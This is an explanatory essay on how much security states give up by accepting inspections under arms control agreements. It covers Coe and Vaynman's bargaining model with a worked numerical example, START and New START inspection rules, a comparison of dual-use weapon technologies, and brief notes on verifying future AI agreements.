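# What determines how much security states lose by being transparent under arms and AI agreements

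## What it means for transparency to cost security

An arms control treaty may allow an inspector to visit a naval base to count one kind of weapon. The inspector will also see which ships are in port, what is on the quay and how the crews work, and some of this could help the inspector's government in a war. Political scientists call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) introduced. Information that proves a state's compliance with an agreement can also give the observer a military advantage. How much security a state loses varies greatly with the weapon, the state and the method of checking. If the loss is large enough, two states may refuse a deal that would have left both better off.

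The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994, let inspectors from Russia and three other former Soviet republics count the warheads on missiles aboard American submarines. The U.S. Navy's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Compliance and Implementation* (2005), an instruction to the fleet, describes the procedure. At each of two bases, in Georgia and in Washington State, the inspectors received a diagram showing every missile submarine within 5 kilometres and chose one submarine and one of its launch tubes. Navy staff moved the submarine to a special wharf, opened the tube, took off the missile's nose fairing and fitted a cover over the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. The cover hid the cones' dimensions but still allowed a count. Inspectors could stand on the deck but could not go below. At least two of them also had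 the right to keep the chosen tube in sight, normally from within 50 metres, to make sure nobody unloaded it. This could mean long hours on the waterfront, where they might see other Navy activity, so the Navy told its commanders to think carefully before carrying out sensitive operations in the inspectors' presence.

### Why rivals limit arms, and why they have to check

Rivals have a reason to limit arms even when neither trusts the other. Weapons are expensive, and when both sides build them, much of each side's spending only offsets the other's. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of its production. They find arming puzzling for the same reason as war, because the two sides could in principle agree to the outcome the arms race would produce and save the money.

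The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that states fear cheating. A state that builds in secret while its rival holds back may gain a lead before the rival can respond. So each side wants to check on the other, and it wants closer checks when a hidden violation would shift the balance of power more.

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why rivals fail to reach arms agreements. A state that means to comply can let the other side look wherever it likes, and inspectors cost little next to weapons or wars. In their bargaining model, rivals could always remove their suspicions with more inspection if being watched had no other drawback. They conclude that openness itself must be harmful, because of what the observer can do with the information. Earlier writers on verification knew that worries about spying hindered inspections, but some put more weight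 on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because each government, to protect its own security, refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That may be right, but the two explanations are hard to distinguish, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always say it has secrets to protect.

Not all monitoring reduces security in this way. Unilateral monitoring means watching another state without its consent, through satellites, spies or public sources. In cooperative monitoring, the watched state agrees to admit inspectors, accept cameras or sensors on its sites, or hand over declarations. START used both. Under the U.S. Navy's rules, satellites alone could confirm that a shipyard had cut the missile compartment out of an old submarine, as long as the hull stayed outdoors and uncovered throughout, but inspectors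 had to be on deck to count warheads.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that unilateral monitoring avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, because a satellite photographs a base whether or not there is a treaty. Vaynman accepts that a promise not to hide things from satellites makes spying easier, but expects this to matter less as satellites become plentiful. States therefore lose security under an agreement mainly through cooperative monitoring.

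### Severity, and the two quantities behind it

Severity is the rate at which a state loses security as it becomes more transparent. Suppose two governments each accept measures that raise the chance of catching a violation from 50 to 80 per cent. One reveals the layout of a few storage sheds, and the other reveals the readiness of its fleet. They have become equally transparent, but the trade-off is far more severe for the second government. The rate can also change as transparency increases. A few visits to sites the host chooses may reveal almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection by the last few percentage points may require access to almost everything.

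Behind this rate lie two separate quantities: how intrusive the checking must be to catch a violation, and how much harm a given intrusion does. They are easy to run together. Vaynman at one point ties severity to the cost of added transparency and at another to the cost of added intrusiveness, and these need not match when the weapons differ. Write $T$ for transparency (the chance that a violation comes to light), $I$ for the intrusiveness of the checking and $L$ for the security lost. Severity is then

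$$\frac{dL}{dT} = \frac{dI}{dT} \times \frac{dL}{dI}$$

Nobody has a unit for intrusion or for lost security, so the equation is useful mainly for distinguishing the two. It also shows that the trade-off can be severe even when each visit does almost no harm, if catching a violation takes a great many visits.

The weapon and the wording of the limit mostly determine how intrusive verification must be. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in reactors and in enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are typically large and few. Weaponisation is quick and small in scale, and it could be done at many military bases and pass for conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need far more access to have the same chance of detecting a violation.

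The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, found the same difficulty with nuclear cruise missiles on ships. According to its *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), inspection becomes much more intrusive as the items being limited get smaller. The factories for these missiles could look like any other light-industrial plant, and a determined cheat could bypass every facility between the factory and the ship. Ballistic missiles usually had to pass through a final assembly plant, where a monitor could wait for them.

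The same inspection harms a closed state more than an open one. Coe and Vaynman describe an imaginary example of each. In the open state, a free press reports on military affairs, and civilian firms with no role in security own the sites to be inspected. In the closed state, the government controls the press, and the military runs the sites and helps keep order at home, so an inspector might learn about corruption or dissent in the ranks as well as about weapons.

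Even for a single state, the harm from transparency is open to dispute. The US Navy objected to inspections aboard its ships partly because foreign inspectors would learn about the ships' vulnerabilities, damage control, quieting and mix of weapons. Supporters of limits thought this fear was exaggerated and noted that the United States had already agreed to intrusive inspections under START, with measures to shield sensitive items. OTA also judged that shipboard inspections could help track which missiles the ships carried from day to day, but that no monitoring scheme under discussion could detect a hidden stockpile. A navy that admitted inspectors might therefore suffer the full loss of security without assuring its rival that it had no such stockpile.

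### Where the list of factors comes from

Four factors affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is co-location, the presence of other secrets at the site or in the organisation that inspectors must see. A submarine's missile tubes, for example, cannot be separated from its quieting equipment because both are in the same hull. The second is existing openness, or how much outsiders already know about a state and its security establishment. The more they know, the less an inspection can give away. The third is the choice of monitoring tools, which differ in what else they pick up. A person can look around a site, while a fixed camera records only what it points at, and with some tools the host can confirm what was collected. The fourth is how the observer is likely to use the information. The floor plan of a palace is far more useful to a government that hopes to overthrow the host, as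 Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq believed the United States did, than to one that only wants to verify a treaty.

This list draws on two articles. In 2019 Coe and Vaynman wrote that severity should depend on attributes of the agreed limit and of the monitored state, and they discussed co-location and openness among the state's attributes. Two years later Vaynman named those two as examples of factors, added the tools, and called the earlier account of the conditions "preliminary". The observer's likely use of what it learns comes from the 2019 model, in which a deal fails if the observer would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement. Neither article presents its list as complete.

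The factors can conflict, because a country can be very open about its politics and budgets and still have a lot to lose from inspections of its factories. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* (1988) reported that American experts disagreed about whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more from mutual inspections after the two countries agreed to ban ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. William R. Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, expected the United States to get more use from the same amount of information, because it had always been the more open country. A Pentagon official said the Soviets could look for violations by sending a reporter to congressional hearings. Other experts expected the Soviet Union to gain slightly more, because its inspectors would be looking for advanced technology, while the Americans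 would mostly be trying to work out how many weapons Soviet factories had produced.

### Disclosure that procedure can prevent, and disclosure that it cannot

The same article recounts a Soviet defector's claim that Soviet officials visited American aircraft plants with adhesive on their soles, and that the metal filings that stuck to them revealed which alloys the plants used. This is one defector's account, and it concerns ordinary visits, not treaty inspections, but sweeping the floors could have prevented the loss it describes. Soviet hosts took precautions before an international team came to the chemical depot at Shikhany, painting the walls, repaving the roads and brushing over the ground. One US official thought they did this to stop anyone from taking samples.

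Much of what inspectors might learn is avoidable in this sense, because it has nothing to do with the agreement and the host can shield it. A cover that hides a secret could also hide a violation, so inspectors need a way to check it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant* described how Soviet inspectors at a San Diego plant in 1988 could lift the tarpaulins over top-secret projects just long enough to see that no missile launcher was underneath. For the Trident II submarine missile, a United States Government text allowed inspectors 15 minutes to view the covered front section, and then added a measuring device to confirm that the cover sat as it had at an earlier demonstration.

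Other losses remain whatever procedure the states adopt. Vaynman calls the trade-off immutable when the information that proves compliance is the same information that does the harm. For example, to let a rival verify that its bases don't hold a certain weapon, a state has to reveal where the bases are, and the rival can then target them. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required such disclosures until it expired in early 2026, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required each side to hand over scale diagrams of its missile, submarine and air bases, with geographic coordinates, major roads and the location of each missile silo. Inspectors could then confirm a silo's position on site with a satellite receiver. If the declared coordinates were exact to the second,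 the reading had to match them to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south.

An unavoidable disclosure can still do little harm to a state's security. Silos do not move, and satellites could find them without any treaty, so declaring their coordinates revealed little new to the other side. Missiles on mobile launchers are harder to locate. For those missiles, the diagrams had to show the basing areas and the fixed structures in them, which revealed much less than the position of each launcher on patrol would have. Negotiators can partly control how much disclosure is unavoidable, because they decide what the limit covers and what counts as proof.

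### Kinds of evidence

The size of these losses is harder to show than governments' fear of them. A state that learns a secret during an inspection has strong reasons to keep quiet about it, and the state that lost the secret may never find out.

A formal model such as Coe and Vaynman's shows what follows from its assumptions, for instance that a severe enough trade-off can rule out every possible deal, but not how severe the trade-off was between two real states. Government archives are better evidence of severity, because they record what officials believed they would lose and sometimes show them changing position once that belief changed. The officials may have been wrong, though, and Coe and Vaynman note that internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than American ones. Comparing many weapon technologies can reveal a pattern that no single negotiation would, but researchers have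 to decide how to classify each weapon, and a correlation may have other causes.

Treaty texts and military instructions are good evidence of what states allowed and guarded against, but not of what inspectors learned. Accounts of actual inspections give more direct evidence of the losses, but they cover only inspections that states accepted or had forced on them. They leave out cases in which the feared loss was large enough to prevent any inspection. Tests of monitoring instruments can show whether a device hides the information it should, though a hostile government may distrust a device that passed.

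The record of American and Russian treaty inspections of each other's nuclear forces has stopped growing for now. In late September 2026 the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in force and had not begun talks on a replacement for New START, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Agreements on AI have hardly any operating record, so what an inspector in a data centre might learn has to be inferred mostly from proposals.

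## The bargaining model: what makes the trade-off mild or severe

Coe and Vaynman use a bargaining game between two states to work out when the trade-off rules out a deal. State B may arm, and state A may monitor B.

### How the game works

States A and B dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence, and settle how to divide it anew each time. Both discount future payoffs, so a payoff one period away counts for only a fraction $\delta$ of its value. The game can go on forever, so the whole dispute is worth $1/(1-\delta)$ to the two states together.

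Until B succeeds in arming, every period follows the same order:

1. A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share.
2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$.
4. At the start of the next period, A receives a signal. If B invested, the signal reveals it with probability $\tau_c$ when B is closed and with the higher probability $\tau_o$ when B is open. If B did not invest, the signal never accuses it.

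Conflict here means any costly response to B's arming, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or a build-up of A's own forces. If B succeeds in arming, A learns of it at once and has to make better offers from then on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | weight of next period's payoffs | 0.9 |
| $\lambda$ | chance that one period's investment arms B | 0.1 |
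| $k$ | cost of that investment | 0.1 |
| $\tau_c$ | A's chance of detecting investment when B is closed | 0.2 |
| $\tau_o$ | the same chance when B is open | varies |
| $W_c^A,\ W_c^B$ | value of conflict to A and to B when B is closed | 5 and 3 |
| $W_o^A,\ W_o^B$ | value of conflict when B is open | rises with $\tau_o$; 3 |
| $W_n^A,\ W_n^B$ | value of conflict once B is newly armed | 2 and 7 |
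| $V_c^A,\ V_c^B$ | what A and B expect if they make no deal | 6.47 and 3 |
| $S$ | surplus: what a deal would save the two states | 0.53 |

Openness does harm only by changing the conflict values. Coe and Vaynman assume that opening up never makes conflict worse for A or better for B, so $W_o^A \ge W_c^A$ and $W_o^B \le W_c^B$. If both pairs are equal, inspectors learn nothing of military use and there is no trade-off. Otherwise, $W_o^A$ rises with $\tau_o$, and the faster it rises, the more severe the trade-off.

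Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in arms until it succeeds, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict (Proposition 1). In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman explain that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and A would take advantage by attacking or by offering less. B's secrecy does not hide the arms programme, since A already knows that B is investing, so even a state that cannot conceal its intentions has a reason to keep inspectors out.

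### Closed and open deals

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards B with better offers. If A catches B cheating, the reward stops. In a closed deal, A relies on unilateral monitoring alone, and such a deal is possible if and only if (Proposition 2)

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W_n^B - V_c^B), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1-\delta} - V_c^A - V_c^B .$$

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from being armed, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus $S$, since any more would leave A worse off than with no deal. B loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it.

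So whether a closed deal is possible depends on how well A can watch B without B's help, compared with how much B would gain by cheating (Corollary 1). The transparency requirement, written $\underline{\tau}$, is the lowest chance of detection that deters B.

If A's satellites and spies fall short of this level, B can open up. That changes what A can do on catching B, because A may now prefer to attack while B is still exposed. Let $V_p^A$ and $V_p^B$ be the two states' values after A catches B cheating. They equal $W_o^A$ and $W_o^B$ if attacking an open B pays A more than going back to having no deal, and $V_c^A$ and $V_c^B$ if it does not. An open deal has to meet two conditions (Proposition 3). One is a no-cheating condition of the same form as before:

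$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_o(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W_n^B - V_p^B), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1-\delta} - V_p^A - V_p^B .$$

The other, after a little rearrangement, is a no-exploitation condition:

$$W_o^A + \left[\lambda W_n^B + (1-\lambda)V_c^B - \frac{k}{\delta}\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta} .$$

The bracketed term is what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and then arming openly. A deal must give B at least that much and A at least as much as it could win by attacking a transparent B. If the two amounts add up to more than the total value of what is in dispute, no deal can satisfy both states.

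When inspectors learn nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, and the monitoring never has to be perfect (Corollary 2). Coe and Vaynman call this result counterintuitive because it holds however strongly B is tempted to arm. Suppose B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once if B broke the deal and would respond just as slowly as it would without a deal. The deal therefore leaves A no worse off militarily and saves both sides the cost of arming.

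When there is a trade-off, openness also has an upper limit, the security requirement $\overline{\tau}_o$, which is the highest level at which A still prefers the deal to exploiting what it has learned. B refuses to be more open than this because A cannot commit to not using the information. If unilateral monitoring is too weak for a closed deal, an open deal will occur if and only if $\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}_o$ (Corollary 3).

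### A worked example

The table uses invented values to illustrate the conditions. Without a deal, B expects its conflict value of 3, which is more than the $(\delta\lambda W_n^B - k)/(1-\delta(1-\lambda)) = 2.79$ it would get by relying on its arms programme alone. The programme costs $k/(1-\delta(1-\lambda)) = 0.53$ on average before it succeeds, which leaves 9.47 for the two states to share. Conflict would leave them only 8, so A tolerates the arming and expects $9.47 - 3 = 6.47$. The 0.53 spent on arms is the surplus that a deal could save.

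A closed deal fails because, with a detection chance of 0.2, the left-hand side of the condition is only $0.9 \times 0.28 \times 0.53 = 0.13$, while B's temptation is $-0.1 + 0.09 \times 4 = 0.26$. The two sides are equal at a detection chance of 0.499, so the transparency requirement is about 0.50 per period. At that level, if B keeps trying to cheat, it has an 18 per cent chance of becoming armed before A catches it, compared with 36 per cent under unilateral monitoring.

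Suppose B becomes more transparent, and let A's conflict value be $5 + s(\tau_o - 0.2)$, up to a maximum of 6.9. The slope $s$ measures how severe the trade-off is.

| $s$ | A's conflict value when detection is 0.50 | Levels of detection that support a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | any from about 0.50 up |
| 4 | 6.2 | about 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 8 | 6.9 | none |

With $s=2$, A's conflict value never exceeds 6.6, even when detection is certain. B could get 3.29 by closing and arming openly, which leaves up to 6.71 for A, so A has no reason to attack. With $s=8$, A's conflict value has reached 6.9 by the time detection is good enough to deter B.

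In the middle case, $s=4$, the trade-off has no effect until detection reaches 0.57, because below that level attacking an open B is worth less to A than having no deal. Above 0.57, A demands more from the deal, which leaves less of the surplus to reward B. At about 0.58 the reward is too small to stop B from cheating, even though A is watching more closely. The no-exploitation condition alone would allow detection up to 0.63. Coe and Vaynman define the security requirement by that condition alone, so Corollary 3 allows slightly too many deals. In this example, it predicts a deal when $s$ is between about 4.9 and 5.7, where Proposition 3 rules one out.

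The upper limit comes from what A gains by looking. B's own loss, counterintuitively, can make a deal possible. For example, no deal is possible with $s=4$ and a detection chance of 0.6. If inspections also cut B's conflict value from 3 to 2, a deal becomes possible, because B then has more to fear from being caught while open. To tell whether a deal can hold, one therefore has to know how much the observer could do with the information as well as how much the host expects to lose.

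### What raises the detection needed, and what raises the harm

An agreement needs more transparency when B can arm faster or when new arms would give it a larger military advantage. In the example, if B's chance of arming in one period rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the detection needed rises from 0.50 to 0.69. If being newly armed is worth 6 to B instead of 7, the detection needed falls to 0.29. Coe and Vaynman give nuclear examples of both effects. A state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer watching because a secret programme is more likely to succeed quickly. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less watching than a limit of zero because a few hidden warheads matter less when a hundred are already allowed.

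The items an agreement limits are harder to detect when they are small, could be at many sites or resemble civilian goods. Unilateral monitoring then works less well, so the parties are more likely to need inspectors, and each improvement in detection requires more access. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman adds that technologies that help a state conceal or deceive have the same effect.

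How much A gains from that access depends on what else A can see there. Other secrets at the site raise $s$, as do a closed political system and military control of the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same reasoning to AI training runs and expects the most trouble where permitted and prohibited work share a facility.

The slope $s$ therefore depends on how much access each gain in detection requires and on the military value to A of what that access reveals. Coe and Vaynman's two examples each vary one of these factors. A ban on weaponising fissile material needs more access than a ban on producing it, and their closed state gives away more per visit than their open one.

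The effects multiply. Suppose that a production ban has a slope of 2 in the open state, that a weaponisation ban needs twice as much access, and that the closed state reveals twice as much for the same access. The open state can then accept either ban, though the weaponisation ban works only in the narrow range from 0.50 to 0.58. The closed state can accept the production ban in that same range. A weaponisation ban has a slope of 8 in the closed state, and no level of inspection will support it. This probably understates the difference between the bans, since producing fissile material is also slow, which lowers the detection a production ban needs.

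Negotiators can change some of these factors. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would see everything and report only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and keep out the other side's spies. States could also ban civilian technology that resembles the weapon, along with the weapon itself. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles. This would have made violations easier to spot but greatly harmed their economies. Their model leaves out this kind of economic harm.

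### When both states can arm

Most rivals both have weapons to limit, and it might seem that mutual inspections would cancel out. The appendix extends the game to test this. In a closed deal between two states that can both arm, the surplus has to cover both temptations at once (Proposition 5):

$$\delta S \;\ge\; \sum_{i=A,B} \frac{-k_i + \delta\lambda_i\,(V_n^i - V_c^i)}{\lambda_i + \tau_c^i(1-\lambda_i)} .$$

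Here $k_i$, $\lambda_i$ and $\tau_c^i$ are the cost, speed and visibility of state $i$'s arming, and $V_n^i$ is what state $i$ expects to get once it alone has newly armed. When one state's arming is hard to see, less surplus is left to keep the other state in compliance.

When both states are open, each can break the deal by arming in secret while the inspectors are still there, by expelling them and arming openly, or by ending its own openness first and then attacking a rival that is still open. Reciprocity does not solve the problem because of this last option, in which a state withdraws its own openness but can still use what it has learned. A deal exists if and only if the values of A's and B's best options add up to no more than $1/(1-\delta)$ (Proposition 6).

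The earlier corollaries also hold here. Without a trade-off, some pair of monitoring levels short of certainty always makes a deal possible (Corollary 5). With a trade-off, an open deal is possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, but not if it is too severe for either (Corollary 6). Because the condition is a sum, a milder trade-off for one state can offset a somewhat more severe one for the other, but an open society cannot fully compensate for a rival with a great deal to hide.

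### How well the assumptions hold

The claim that a deal is always possible without a trade-off depends on short periods. Coe and Vaynman assume that B can make only modest progress before A can react. In the worked example, if B has a 20 per cent chance of arming within one period, even certain detection does not deter it, because B keeps its current share of the dispute while it makes the attempt. If A could react twice as fast, the deal would be possible again. If a state could finish a weapon before its rival had time to respond, fear of cheating alone may prevent a deal.

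*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a similar game around reaction time, in which two countries pause development of the most capable AI systems. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme in the lagging country could catch up with the leader in 12 months at the start but in only 5.74 months two years later. Deterring cheating therefore requires more monitoring over time. In Gan's model, the upper limit on monitoring comes from its price, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible next to the costs of arming and war. Gan leaves out the security that states lose by being transparent. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These durations depend on Gan's assumed monitoring cost, but the rising requirement would matter for Coe and Vaynman's model too, since a deal that starts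 between the two limits could later fall outside them.

Both states in Coe and Vaynman's game also know all the payoffs, so A knows exactly how much it could gain from B's openness, and B knows that A knows. Real governments often misjudge these payoffs. By Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States largely failed to see how dangerous inspections looked to Iraq. If A makes this kind of mistake, it cannot tell whether B is refusing inspections to hide weapons or to protect other secrets. An inspection game in the Nonproliferation Review (2009) includes this problem by assuming that effective inspections reduce the host's secrecy. In that game, willingness to cooperate separates proliferators from innocent states only when proliferation is likely and the costs of punishment are moderate.

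Disclosure in the model can only hurt the host. Coe and Vaynman defend this by arguing that a state would already have revealed any information that helped it, with or without an agreement. States do sometimes gain by showing what they have, and Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that they are more likely to signal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. But if an adversary would believe its own inspectors and not a press release, inspections could bring the host a benefit that it had no other way to get. The assumption therefore makes the trade-off look somewhat worse than it may be for a state whose forces are better than its rivals think. The model makes the trade-off look milder than it is for a weak state that wants others to suspect it of having weapons. Such a state has an extra reason to keep inspectors out, which the model omits because a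 newly armed B always reveals its new strength.

False alarms are a more serious omission. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that a single detection probability cannot describe a verification system. A government could achieve a perfect detection probability by declaring a violation on any evidence, however weak, but the treaty would collapse. A proper description needs both the chance of an accusation when the other side has cheated and the chance of one when it has not.

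Coe and Vaynman accept that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, but expect a modest rate to leave their results qualitatively unchanged. In the worked example, however, a modest rate matters a great deal. If any alarm ends the deal for good, as detected cheating does in their proofs, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period raises the probability of detection needed to sustain the deal from 0.50 to about 0.83. Even before counting any loss of security, a false-alarm rate above roughly 7.6 per cent makes the deal unsustainable even if detection is certain.

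A could respond less drastically by investigating an alarm before acting on it. O'Neill's analysis suggests that it should, because a system good enough to deter cheating also makes any particular alarm less believable. If A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B is cheating, and the system has a detection rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an alarm raises that chance to only about 14 per cent. A would need a closer look to establish whether B is cheating, but B may not be able to allow one safely.

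Coe and Vaynman argue that these factors make the trade-off mild or severe, but they don't measure them. Their two bans and two states are thought experiments, and their game has no separate terms for co-location or political openness, which both enter through $W_o^A$. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. START scores 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82.

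These scores measure how intrusive the checking was, but not how much security states lost through it. START's high score could mean that the two superpowers had little to lose from inspections, or that they had a lot to lose but thought the treaty was worth it. Agreements that the trade-off prevented have no score. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores largely to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the incentive and the ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. If so, a treaty's inspection rules are a poor guide to how severe the trade-off was for the states that signed it.

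## Comparison of 24 weapon technologies: how shared use raises the cost of inspection

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare weapon technologies instead of treaties, so they also cover technologies that states tried and failed to limit. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and they ask why this has ruined some negotiations but hardly affected others.

Their answer depends on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Distinguishability affects how much access inspectors need, and integration affects how much that access reveals. These two quantities determine severity.

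### How shared use exposes other secrets

Vaynman and Volpe use armed drones to show how integration makes inspection riskier for a state's security. If two states limit these drones and allow inspections, the inspectors may find weak points that armed drones share with other military drones, which the agreement doesn't cover. Because the armed forces keep drones at many sites, the inspectors will also see whatever else is there. They also have to visit civilian factories to check that none are secretly building armed models. There they can learn about the country's capacity to build military drones of every kind, and which plants an enemy should bomb or sabotage. Firms may also lose trade secrets, such as the design of an advanced power system, which would help a rival's industry and eventually its armed forces.

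Covering other equipment at a base would prevent some of these losses, but the host can't hide a flaw shared by its other drones if inspectors have to examine the part that contains the flaw.

After the First World War, Germany faced this kind of exposure across much of its industry. As Vaynman and Volpe recount, Allied inspectors had to look for arms production in a country with 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but many machines could do both jobs, and one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors therefore came back repeatedly and without warning. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war, and a state free to refuse might well have done so.

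### How they chose and scored the technologies

The comparison covers every technology that states have used as a stand-alone weapon, or as a platform that carries weapons, since the industrial revolution. Vaynman and Volpe drew candidates from a list of military revolutions, economists' lists of technologies and US government lists of critical technologies, then checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They ended up with 24 technologies, from airships to cyber weapons. They split five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space systems) into two periods each because the technology had changed so much, which makes 29 episodes.

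A technology's distinguishability score depends on whether its military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. Its integration score depends on how many uses it has and how cheap it is to adopt, including whether advances in it spill over into other products. Integration is scored separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, and every score is either high or low.

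A technology's score can change as civilian use grows. Before 2006 there were almost no civilian drones, so a drone was almost certainly military. That year the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence, and by 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. Vaynman and Volpe therefore code drones as distinguishable until 2006 and indistinguishable afterwards.

The table sets out their four hypotheses and the outcomes.

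| Type of technology | What they expected | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | Few obstacles to agreement | 2: space systems before 1970, long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Indistinguishable and widely used | A "dead zone" with hardly any agreements | 5: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones after 2006, biotechnology after 1953, space systems after 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections |
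| Indistinguishable and niche | Agreements with a narrow scope, probably with intrusive inspections | 6: nuclear technology, chemicals, biotechnology before 1953, rockets before 1970, rifles before 1840, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, none on the others |
| Distinguishable and widely used | Agreements that avoid inspections or restrict them | 16: mostly conventional arms, such as aircraft, artillery and warships | Some limit on all 16 |

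Among the 16 distinguishable and widely used technologies, Vaynman and Volpe count eight cases in which states agreed to limits without any cooperative monitoring, including machine guns, laser weapons, and warships under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. In seven other cases, states allowed inspections but restricted them. For example, the Korean Armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go. In the three remaining cases, airships, railway guns and torpedoes, the victors of a war imposed limits on the losers, and Vaynman and Volpe treat these as neutral. The cases add up to 18 rather than 16 because air defences and submarines are each counted in two groups.

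The counts support the theory's claim about distinguishability more strongly than its claim about integration. All 18 distinguishable episodes produced some limit, compared with only 4 of the 11 indistinguishable ones. Among those 11, states reached agreements on three of the six niche technologies and one of the five widely used ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but if the four agreements had been distributed at random among the 11 episodes, at least three would have involved niche technologies about 35 per cent of the time.

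Integration might instead affect how states monitor an agreement. The eight cases without inspectors are ambiguous evidence for this. A state that can identify its rival's battleships from outside the shipyard doesn't need inspectors, regardless of how much they would see inside. Some of the eight also fit the category poorly. The agreement on early drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries coordinate their exports. A violation would be a sale, so there is no weapons site to inspect. The main agreement on conventional explosives, the Ottawa mine ban, requires states to report on their own mines and allows challenge inspections when others suspect a violation, which is usually defined as cooperative monitoring. The records of particular negotiations provide better evidence that integration increases the security risk of inspection.

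### Anti-satellite weapons

Space systems went from the easiest group to the hardest. In the 1960s, satellites did a few expensive jobs, and outsiders could often tell which were military. Early spy satellites generally flew over the poles. The United States launched its military satellites into polar orbit from California, while many of NASA's scientific missions left from Florida. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but had no verification provisions, because American officials trusted US intelligence to detect a significant violation. They also saw little reason for either side to cheat, since ballistic missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply and effectively.

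Inspections would have risked exposing secrets even then. According to Vaynman and Volpe, US officials considered inspecting launches but worried that the Soviet Union would ask to inspect the launches of American reconnaissance satellites in return. Space technology scored low on integration at the time, but the satellites' capabilities were still closely guarded.

During the 1970s both scores changed. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it. Conventional forces came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began selling satellite services to shipping and other industries. The superpowers tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

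The Carter administration decided in 1978 to seek a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons, although senior officials had recognised the year before that verification would be extremely difficult. Vaynman and Volpe show from the American archives that Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, in the ban. The Americans replied that the Shuttle would not serve as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to check this. The Americans also worried that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the thaw in December 1979. The same governments were still able to sign the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles six months before the invasion.

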